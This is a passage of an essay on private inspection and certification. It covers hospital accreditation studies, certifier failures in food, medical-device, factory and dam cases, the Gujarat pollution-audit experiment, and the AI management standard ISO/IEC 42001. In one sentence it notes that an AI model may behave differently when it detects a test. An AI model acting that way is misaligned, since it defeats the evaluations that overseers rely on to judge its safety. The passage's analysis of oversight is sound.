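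The design compares each hospital with itself a few weeks earlier or later, so the result cannot come from better hospitals choosing accreditation. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of stay during inspections, which suggests that hospitals were not turning patients away.

The improvement also did not seem to come from the things inspectors check. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School news article by Miller, reports that it had no direct connection with measures such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were more careful because someone was watching. They have no direct evidence of this, since nobody recorded what the staff did differently.

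The study offers some support for accreditation, since inspection apparently helps patients, at least for a week. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths by staying as vigilant all year.

Surveyors may be seeing a hospital that is slightly safer than the one patients use for the rest of the three-year accreditation cycle. The comparison weeks include the three after the surveyors left, when deaths were higher again, so the extra care does not seem to last. Unannounced visits prevent a hospital from making cosmetic improvements in advance, but staff still notice the surveyors once they arrive. AI developers face a similar problem when testing models, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

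The study does not show whether accreditation helps overall. All its hospitals were accredited, and it compared survey weeks with ordinary weeks, so it could not detect a permanent benefit that would have been present in both.

### Accredited hospitals and state-surveyed ones

Lam and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared privately accredited hospitals with hospitals that state agencies surveyed instead, using data on 4.2 million Medicare patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-surveyed ones. Among patients who had common operations, 2.4% died within 30 days at both kinds of hospital.

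That means 102 deaths per 1,000 medical patients at accredited hospitals and 106 at the others. Four fewer deaths per 1,000 would be a considerable benefit if accreditation caused the difference. But the 95% confidence interval ran from about one fewer death to eight, and the difference did not reach the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. They set it because they were testing several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would differ by chance. For surgery, where hospital accreditation began, there was no difference.

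The Joint Commission replied that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare, particularly in size and teaching status. CMS figures for 2021 support the claim about size. Private accreditors covered 3,503 ordinary hospitals and 446 critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly rural. State agencies covered 769 ordinary and 914 critical access hospitals. Critical access hospitals therefore made up 11% of the accredited group and 54% of the state-surveyed group.

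The Commission is right that the groups differ, but the difference could bias the result in either direction. Large hospitals often receive the sickest patients, including some that small hospitals transfer to them. If Lam and colleagues' adjustments did not fully account for this, their study would understate the benefit of accreditation. But large teaching hospitals also have specialists and equipment that a rural hospital lacks. In Barnett and colleagues' data, the unadjusted death rate at major teaching hospitals was lower than the average for all hospitals, even in ordinary weeks. If such hospitals save more patients for reasons unrelated to accreditation, Lam and colleagues' comparison would overstate the benefit.

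The Commission also points to the wider literature, in which most studies of accreditation are favourable. Counting studies is a weak argument, because researchers and journals are less interested in publishing findings that accreditation made no difference. Many studies also measure whether hospitals follow recommended practices. According to a summary of the Barnett study from the federal government's patient safety network, earlier research had linked accreditation to better performance on some of these measures. But an accreditor that requires a practice will find more of it in the hospitals it accredits, whether or not more patients survive.

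State-surveyed hospitals also have inspectors and must meet the same Medicare conditions, so Lam and colleagues were comparing private inspection with public inspection. Their finding on deaths gives critics no reason to think that hospitals would be equally safe with neither. It modestly supports deemed status, since patients at accredited hospitals died no more often than patients at hospitals that government inspectors had checked.

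This is hard to reconcile with accreditors missing most of the serious deficiencies, unless many of those deficiencies rarely kill anyone. An unlit fire exit, for example, makes no difference to a patient with pneumonia on an ordinary night, and a hospital can go decades without a serious fire. Thirty-day death rates would reflect poor nursing fairly quickly, but they would almost never reflect a bad exit. Mortality studies could therefore hardly detect the consequences in the area where the Commission missed the largest share of deficiencies. The best evidence that missed deficiencies do little harm applies to frequent harms and hardly at all to rare disasters.

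### Accreditors as consultants

Hospitals pay accreditors to inspect them, and some also pay for advice on passing the inspection. A nonprofit affiliate of the Joint Commission has sold such advice since 1986, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). Accreditors' services include mock surveys, in which consultants simulate the real inspection and report their findings.

CMS began to investigate after a critical *Wall Street Journal* article in 2017, and asked for public comments the following year. In about half of the 128 responses, mostly from accreditors and the facilities that use their advice, commenters saw no conflict of interest. Others worried that an accreditor might overlook faults at a client's hospital to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate faults at other hospitals to sell them advice. The accreditors said that internal barriers, which they call firewalls,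 kept their accreditation and advice businesses separate.

CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024 and published the final version as *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). From June 2027, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility before its initial survey or in the 12 months before a repeat survey. On the usual three-year cycle, it may still sell consulting during the other 24 months. Accreditors can also still offer general education, and facilities can hire unrelated consultants at any time.

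Opponents argued that hospitals most need help in the months before a survey, and that nobody understands a standard better than the body that wrote it. The second point is reasonable. CMS replied that advice soon after a survey is more likely to lead to lasting changes, whereas advice shortly before the next one encourages temporary fixes. CMS's reply fits Barnett and colleagues' finding that the improvement in survey weeks did not last.

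The rule also bars owners, surveyors and other employees of an accreditor from taking part in the survey of a facility where they or their close relatives have an interest. CMS had recently found two cases in which a surveyor also worked for a facility that the accreditor was inspecting. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) said that some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety. In a memo to state agencies, CMS (2026) added that some accreditors gave facilities notice of visits or let them choose periods when no survey would take place.

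These reforms are cheap, costing an estimated $2.6 million a year according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). They address accreditors' consulting income but not the ordinary conflict of interest that arises because hospitals pay their accreditors. Hospitals can still choose between accreditors, which may differ in strictness. In fiscal year 2021 the Joint Commission denied accreditation 4 times in 913 hospital surveys, while a smaller competitor, DNV, did so 13 times in 167. However, a larger share of DNV's surveys were initial ones, where a serious deficiency requires a denial, so the figures do not prove that the Commission was lenient.

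The rule also requires accreditors to use the wording of Medicare's own conditions as their minimum standards, although they can add stricter requirements. This more or less reverses the 1965 arrangement, under which Medicare's standards could not be stricter than the Commission's.

CMS is also replacing the validation survey. State inspectors will accompany the accreditor's surveyors and judge how well they work, instead of putting the hospital through a second full survey afterwards (Missouri Hospital Association, *CMS Finalizes Changes To Requirements for Accrediting Organizations*, 2026). This removes the old arguments about timing, since both teams will see the same wards on the same day. An accreditor that scores badly will have to publish a plan for improving.

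But surveyors, like nurses, may be more careful when someone is watching. In 2004 GAO criticised the Joint Commission's trial of a new survey method, which had produced tougher results at 18 hospitals, partly because an observer from head office had accompanied each surveyor. GAO had earlier found signs that state inspectors of nursing homes were also more careful when federal officials went with them. The old validation surveys were crude, and the pandemic had already stopped them in March 2020, but they checked the work of surveyors who had no observer beside them. The government learned from those checks how much accreditors were missing.

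## Disasters at certified sites and an experiment on who pays the auditor, 2008–2019

Few factories, mines or food plants get a second inspection like the ones state agencies gave accredited hospitals. When a private auditor misses a danger at an industrial site, the public usually learns about it only after someone gets hurt. For four disasters between 2008 and 2019, court rulings, hearings and news reports contain enough evidence to piece together what the certifier had checked.

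### A "superior" peanut plant

In March 2008 Eugene Hatfield spent less than a day inspecting a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia, that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He worked for the American Institute of Baking (AIB), which audits suppliers for large food companies, and he rated the plant's food safety "superior". Federal investigators later discovered that the plant had been shipping products contaminated with salmonella for at least nine months. According to Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a law firm's copy of a New York Times investigation, the outbreak probably killed nine people and made an estimated 22,500 ill. Official counts include only a small fraction of illnesses. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports at least 691 illnesses by 19 March 2009.

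The company knew Hatfield was coming and paid for the visit. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that salmonella readily contaminates peanuts. He asked for more time, but the company agreed to pay for it only at future audits. AIB's standard audit covered good manufacturing practices, such as cleanliness and maintenance, and did not require a test for bacteria. The standard audit cost about $1,000, compared with $20,000 to $30,000 for AIB's most thorough audit, according to Food Engineering's *FDA recalls continue on salmonella*.

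Hatfield confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products, but he did not ask to see any salmonella results. Food Engineering reports that seven tests came back positive for salmonella in early 2008, and that the company retested, got negative results and shipped the product.

Other inspectors also misjudged the plant. Georgia's state inspectors found only minor problems, and a second private auditor gave it 91 out of 100. But Nestlé's own auditors inspected the company's facilities in 2002 and 2006, and Nestlé rejected it as a supplier.

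Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that his company had relied on AIB's audits, according to Supermarket News. When reporters asked some of the plant's workers why they had not pursued their own concerns, they also cited the good audits. A certificate can therefore itself do harm if it reassures the people best placed to notice a problem.

CIDRAP's *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a criminal investigation of the Peanut Corporation and that the company's president refused to answer questions at a House hearing. The penalty for AIB seems to have been commercial. Costco, which had already limited AIB to auditing bakeries, told its suppliers to stop using AIB altogether.

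### Breast implants with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used industrial-grade silicone in its breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. European law requires the maker of such a device to get approval from a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality management system and the implants' design file, according to *French PIP/TÜV decision* by the law firm CMS.

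TÜV Rheinland said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). But PIP's own records contained evidence of the fraud, since the company had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. An auditor could have noticed this by comparing the two figures, without examining any implants.

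French courts took a decade to decide whether TÜV Rheinland, the auditor, should have noticed the problem with PIP's implants. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each woman in the case. An appeals court cleared it in 2015, ruling that it did not have to take samples or test implants already on sale. France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that EU law requires a notified body, such as TÜV Rheinland, to take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. The certifier's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records, so the court held that it should have investigated further.

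In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each in compensation, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The court said the substandard gel had leaked and caused medical problems for thousands of patients. A Paris court also found the company negligent that May, according to JURIST's *Paris appeals court orders damages for plaintiffs in breast implant scandal* (2021). But TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises that the court dismissed many of the claims, notably those over implants from before September 2006. France's highest court was still ruling on these cases in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

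### A fire in Karachi

On 20 August 2012 RINA, an Italian company, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. A separate accreditation body had approved RINA to issue SA8000 certificates. On 11 September, three weeks after the certification, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers.

SA8000 requires a safe and healthy workplace, so the certificate covered fire safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) note in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of the workers. Clean Clothes Campaign, which advocates for garment workers, cites a computer simulation of how the factory's defects kept people from escaping in time.

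It is less clear what RINA's auditors saw. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 certification as an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. A manager can unlock an exit for an auditor and lock it again the next day, but bars on the windows are harder to hide. Just Style (2018) reports that RINA defended its work.

In 2018 survivors, unions and campaigners filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies but cannot award damages. According to OECD Watch, the complaint alleged that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that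 would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits.

### A dam declared stable

In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people, or 272 in counts that include two unborn babies. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable.

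According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, TÜV SÜD had already reported poor drainage at the dam in March 2018, but Vale largely ignored the certifier's recommendations. The dam also fell short of the required stability factor, a measure of its strength relative to the forces acting on it. In the Centre's account, the engineers still certified the dam as safe, using a different and faulty method of calculation.

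TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the failure and believes that its subsidiary and Vale complied with the local laws and standards of the time, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021).

No court has settled the matter. About 1,400 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for around €600 million, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court still had technical evidence and witnesses to hear. In Brazil, criminal proceedings against employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD opened in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). Hearings for the 17 defendants will continue into 2027. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their own investigation by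 early 2027, eight years after the collapse.

### Why the audits failed

The audits' limited scope partly explains the peanut and implant cases, because one audit did not require a salmonella test and the other assessed a process. Limited scope has contributed to other food outbreaks too. In 2007 AIB gave an "excellent" rating to the plant that made Veggie Booty, a children's snack. The audit did not cover the supplier whose spices contained salmonella, and as many as 2,000 people fell ill. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) describes a melon farm that an auditor rated "superior" a few weeks before its fruit caused a deadly outbreak. The auditor had graded the farm against basic industry standards, not the FDA's safety guidance. But scope cannot explain Karachi or Brumadinho, where the certificates covered the hazards that killed people.

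PIP and the Peanut Corporation both concealed what they were doing, but the evidence was in their own files. The auditors could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its sales, or asked the Peanut Corporation for its salmonella results. The concealment worked partly because the auditors checked that procedures existed but didn't look closely at the resulting records.

Announced visits make concealment easier. Before one inspection, AIB's auditor told the Peanut Corporation that "we need to get your plant set up for any audit". The California meat company Westland/Hallmark passed 17 audits in 2007. An undercover video from that year showed its workers using forklifts to force sick cows into the slaughterhouse, a practice they presumably hid from auditors.

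Lack of expertise is easier to fix. After the outbreak, Hatfield wrote to a food safety expert that he had never thought the bacteria would survive in something like peanut butter. A specialist would have known they could, and would probably have asked for the test results. Costco's head of food safety said AIB's people were "bakery experts" who were lost in a peanut butter plant.

The evidence on commercial pressure is mixed. Hatfield had solicited the Blakely plant's business before first auditing it in 2007, although AIB pointed out that its auditors earned salaries, not commission. Bart Stupak, who chaired the House investigation, called the relationship "cozy", according to Medical Xpress (2009). He said auditors reached completely different conclusions when the Peanut Corporation was not paying them, as Nestlé's auditors did. But the insurer American International Group paid for the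 audit that scored the plant 91 out of 100, and then sold the company insurance against recall costs. The insurer stood to lose money from contamination, as boiler insurers did from explosions, and it still got a poor audit.

If the Centre's account of Brumadinho is right, the inspectors had found the danger and the certificate was issued anyway. Similarly, auditors identified numerous problems at Nebraska Beef in the months before a 2006 *E. coli* outbreak that sickened at least 17 people, and federal officials found that the company had not carried out the auditors' recommendations. Nebraska Beef disputes that it was to blame. Better training or surprise visits would not have helped in either case, because the problems had already been found but no one refused to sign or stopped the work.

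### What certifiers risk in court

Lawsuits give certifiers a reason to be careful, but any penalty comes late. A boiler insurer had to pay soon after an explosion. TÜV Rheinland first lost in court three years after PIP's implants left the market, and the German case over Brumadinho is still undecided after more than seven years. RINA left mediation without agreeing to pay anything.

The French ruling also gives certifiers an incentive not to examine a manufacturer's records. TÜV Rheinland was at risk because its side said it had looked at PIP's records, and a certifier that never opened them might have had a better defence. The US Supreme Court had worried about such deliberate ignorance in the ASME case.

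American courts usually limit when outsiders can hold financial auditors liable, but they are more willing to hold a company responsible if it undertakes to protect people's safety and fails, according to Bill Marler's *Liability of Private Outside Food Safety Auditors for Injuries to Consumers*. Marler represents victims of food poisoning, so he has an interest in the question. A law journal article, *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence*, argues for such liability to counter the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay their own auditors. But certifiers facing large claims may raise their prices or turn away the riskiest clients, which need inspection most.

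### How many failures would be too many?

Famous failures are a biased sample, because newspapers do not report on a factory that unlocks its fire exits after an audit and never burns down. AIB said it inspected more than 10,000 food sites in 2008. That year it rated two Peanut Corporation plants, in Georgia and Texas, "superior", and investigators later found salmonella at both. Two failures in 10,000 is 0.02%, which sounds like an excellent record.

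But most of those sites were probably safe, so, as with hospitals, the share of dangerous plants that passed is a fairer measure. Nobody knows that share, because nobody knows how many of the sites were seriously contaminated. AIB missed 1% of them if there were 200 and it caught the other 198, but all of them if there were only the two.

Even that figure would not show whether certification prevents disasters. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare certified plants with similar uncertified ones. Suppose that each year one in 10,000 uncertified plants causes a deadly outbreak, and that certification halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the researcher would need about 470,000 plant-years of records from each group. With 10,000 plants in each group, that would take 47 years, during which the uncertified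 plants would have about 47 outbreaks and the certified ones about half as many. Neither four disasters nor a decade without one is therefore enough to judge whether certification as a whole works.

Inspecting sites a second time and counting common faults is more practical. State inspectors did this at accredited hospitals, and a team of economists did it at factories in India, where they also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

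### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

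Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

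The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the others kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

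Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, instead of being widely spread as honest readings would have been.

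| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Only about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, so the auditors hid at least 65% of the violations, and at least a third of the readings they reported as within the limit were false. These percentages come from ordinary plants that had not had an accident, so they provide a failure rate that the four disasters cannot.

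The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This rules out the possibility that the new system had simply attracted better auditors. A remaining cluster of readings below the limit indicates that some false reporting continued.

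A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

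The regulator's habits explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits when those audits could lead to a serious penalty, so truthful reports to a regulator that couldn't impose one might have changed nothing.

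Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The changes also reinforce one another, because a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needs repeat business from the plant still has a reason to be lenient. Over time, the people repeating the measurements might begin to collude with auditors.

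The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment mandatory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for it, though Mongabay India (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest.

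### Auditors' training and relationships

In Gujarat a second person could repeat a reading with the same instrument. Many audits depend more on judgement, so the auditor's skills and relationships matter too. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked the factories against the codes of conduct that brands impose on their suppliers, on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. They reported an average of 6.5 violations per visit.

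The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid. They reported 4% fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they noticed last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers.

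Each extra auditing course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations per audit, or about one more for every seven courses. A graduate degree had no detectable effect. Experience also increased the number of violations reported, but with diminishing returns. All-male teams reported fewer violations than mixed or all-female ones.

Nobody inspected these factories a second time, so the true number of violations is unknown. Short and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of a better audit. This is generally reasonable, but a pedantic team can also produce a long list. The company did not assign auditors at random, but it chose them mainly for their languages and availability, which makes serious bias less likely.

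The 8% effect of supplier payment is much smaller than the change in Gujarat, probably in part because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Suppliers that paid therefore had less opportunity than plants in Gujarat to shop around for a lenient auditor. The power to choose and dismiss the auditor may matter more than who pays. The comparison cannot reveal violations that auditors missed no matter who paid.

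Unannounced audits found only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In Gujarat, plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming, yet reports became far more accurate under the new one. Surprise may matter more for hazards that a manager can remove in minutes, such as a locked fire exit.

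## ISO/IEC 42001 and what its auditors check, 2017–2026

An auditor visiting an AI developer works from ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, and from the limits that the developer has set for itself. The auditor can seldom compare a measurement with a legal limit, as auditors in Gujarat could with chimney readings, because hardly any law sets a figure for how often a model may give dangerous answers.

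SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote the standard. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) dates the pre-draft stage from 26 August 2020 and the draft from 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. National members could vote on the final draft from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to ISO (2023). The standard came out on 18 December, almost four months after the due date in ISO's catalogue entry (2023).

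ISO/IEC 42001 preceded the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, by about seven months. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the two. The Act's first prohibitions applied in February 2025, and a 2026 amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so the standard's lead was longer in practice. Hartford, by comparison, was inspecting factory boilers some forty years before the first state code. The hazard that ISO/IEC 42001 addressed first is also harder to identify than Hartford's, because the standard, like ISO 14001, leaves each organisation to identify its own hazards.

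### What the clauses require

India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, under the same headings as other ISO management standards, so a company already certified to ISO 9001 will recognize most of the layout.

Under clause 4, the organisation determines its role, for instance as a producer that builds AI systems, a provider that offers them to others or a customer that uses them. It then decides which activities the management system will cover. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, the only external issue that the clause specifically requires every organisation to consider. Clause 5 requires top managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 7 covers staff competence, resources and documents.

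Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and to repeat its assessments at set intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 adds measurement, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. When a fault is found, clause 10 requires the organisation to correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

Most of the work specific to AI falls under clause 6. The organisation must first set criteria for telling acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, but the clause does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The organisation then identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. For each risk, it estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and "where applicable" the realistic likelihood. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The method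 must be consistent enough that repeated assessments give comparable results.

A search that starts from the organisation's own objectives can miss harm to other people. A bank may meet all its targets even if its lending model wrongly rejects a group of applicants. The impact assessment is meant to catch such cases. It covers how deploying a system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through its intended use and "foreseeable misuse". The standard's guidance suggests looking at health, elections, national security and access to loans, among other things, and consulting outside experts where necessary.

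The organisation must document the results of the impact assessment and consider them in its risk assessment. It decides whether to show them to anyone else, and no clause requires it to stop a release because of a bad result. Dhiman notes that a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005, sets out the impact assessment in more detail. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) lists that standard among the additions of 2025. A company can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following ISO/IEC 42005.

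Once it has assessed its risks, the organisation writes a plan for treating them. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

### Controls a company may leave out

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. A control here is any measure that changes a risk, from a policy document to a technical device. Twenty-five of the 38 require the organisation to document something.

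The control on testing, for example, requires the organisation to "define and document verification and validation measures" for an AI system and specify criteria for using them. Under the accompanying guidance, the organisation should then evaluate the system against its criteria and, if the system falls short, reconsider or manage the deficiencies. The organisation may therefore decide to go ahead with a system that failed a test. The control on deployment is firmer because the organisation must ensure that "appropriate requirements are met" before it deploys a system, although it writes those requirements itself.

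An organisation may leave out controls listed in Annex A, for example because its risk assessment did not find them necessary. It compares the controls it needs with the Annex A list, adds any others it wants, and writes a statement of applicability that lists the necessary controls and explains why some were included and others excluded.

Many exclusions are harmless. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot and never trains a model has little use for controls on preparing training data, and can explain that in a sentence. Other exclusions matter more, such as leaving out the control that requires a way for outsiders to report harm a system has done. A developer might justify this by saying its risk assessment found no outsiders whom the system could harm. An auditor should reject that explanation if the developer's impact assessment describes such people. If both assessments overlooked them,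 the documents would be consistent, and the auditor would have to know the technology well to notice the gap.

Annex B's advice on carrying out each control is often more demanding than the control itself. For example, the control on internal complaints requires only a process for reporting concerns, while the advice adds anonymity, investigators with suitable powers and protection from reprisals. An organisation may adapt the advice or use its own approach, and it doesn't have to explain why in the statement of applicability.

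### Two developers and one model

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, train a language model together and sell it separately. Before release, they test it with 1,000 requests for help breaking into a company's network. The model should refuse them all, but it gives useful help with 30, or 3%.

Alder's risk criteria allow a rate of up to 1%, so it has to address the model's 3% rate. It adds a filter that blocks 22 of the 30 answers, which lowers the rate to 0.8%, and its managers accept the remaining risk. Birch's criteria allow up to 5%. Its managers review the 3% rate, accept it and release the model without a filter.

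At both companies, auditors find written criteria, test records, a comparison of the results with the criteria, and a manager's approval. At Alder they also find a plan for the filter and evidence that somebody checked it works. They find no nonconformity on this point at either company, and both get their certificates. If each company then receives 100,000 such requests a year, and its product performs as it did in the test, Alder's product gives useful help about 800 times and Birch's about 3,000 times.

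A customer could not see this difference from the certificates, which do not have to mention risk criteria. The customer might see it in the statements of applicability, since Alder's should list the filter, but a company shares its statement only "as appropriate".

Now suppose Alder's filter lets 12 answers through, or 1.2%, and the staff are in a hurry and release the model without asking anyone to approve the exception. The auditors would probably record a nonconformity because Alder broke its own rule. Birch would still pass at 3%, so the company with the safer product would get the worse audit report. Alder could avoid another nonconformity next year by raising its limit to 2%, provided it records the change and the right manager approves.

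There are some limits on how lax Birch can be. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so if a law or a customer's contract capped the rate at 2%, the auditors could hold Birch to that. A good auditor would also ask how Birch chose 5%, and might not be satisfied with the answer. But without such a cap, the auditor has no maximum rate to hold Birch to. Dhiman says more generally that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contracts or the law to define unacceptable risk.

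The drafters had a reason for this, since ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size and type, and no single limit could suit a bank's lending model, a hospital's scanner and a chatbot. A figure chosen in 2023 might also be outdated by 2026, given how fast models and tests have changed. Still, a boiler code that let each factory choose its own safe pressure would have done little to protect the people working near the boiler.

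### Who may audit an AI company

In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to the general rulebook for certifiers of management systems. By then certifiers had been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for months, including to Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Under the new rules in ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". These limits on consulting go further than the 2026 rule for American hospital accreditors. However, the ordinary conflict of interest remains, because the company still chooses and pays its certifier.

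Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three full audits. A team leader should have trained under someone who has led at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had led that many by 2025, so until about the end of 2027 experience of three information security audits counts instead.

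The team as a whole must understand the relevant methods, such as machine learning, and the relevant uses, such as fraud detection or healthcare. On paper, a rule like this would have kept a fresh-produce expert from auditing a peanut plant alone. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. However, the certifier defines how deep the knowledge has to be, and one year of work with AI could involve almost any kind of work. Someone who spent that year checking a spam filter's training data would qualify, but might struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a powerful language model properly.

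Under the rules, the certifier also asks before the audit whether the client needs to withhold any information, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If not, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. The certifier can therefore insist on access, but it risks losing the client to a certifier that asks for less.

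Certifiers need insurance or similar cover, in proportion to their clients' revenue, for injury, property damage and financial loss. A note limits this requirement to damage from failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and excludes product liability. The requirement is a sensible precaution after years of litigation over PIP's breast implants, and it gives insurers a reason to take an interest in how carefully certifiers work.

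Accreditation bodies took some time to start checking these certifiers. The American body ANAB recognised its first one, Schellman, in 2024. Its British counterpart, UKAS, accredited its first, BSI, about two years after the standard was published. BSI announced the accreditation in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*, though the think tank CEPA dates it to January 2026.

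### How long an audit takes

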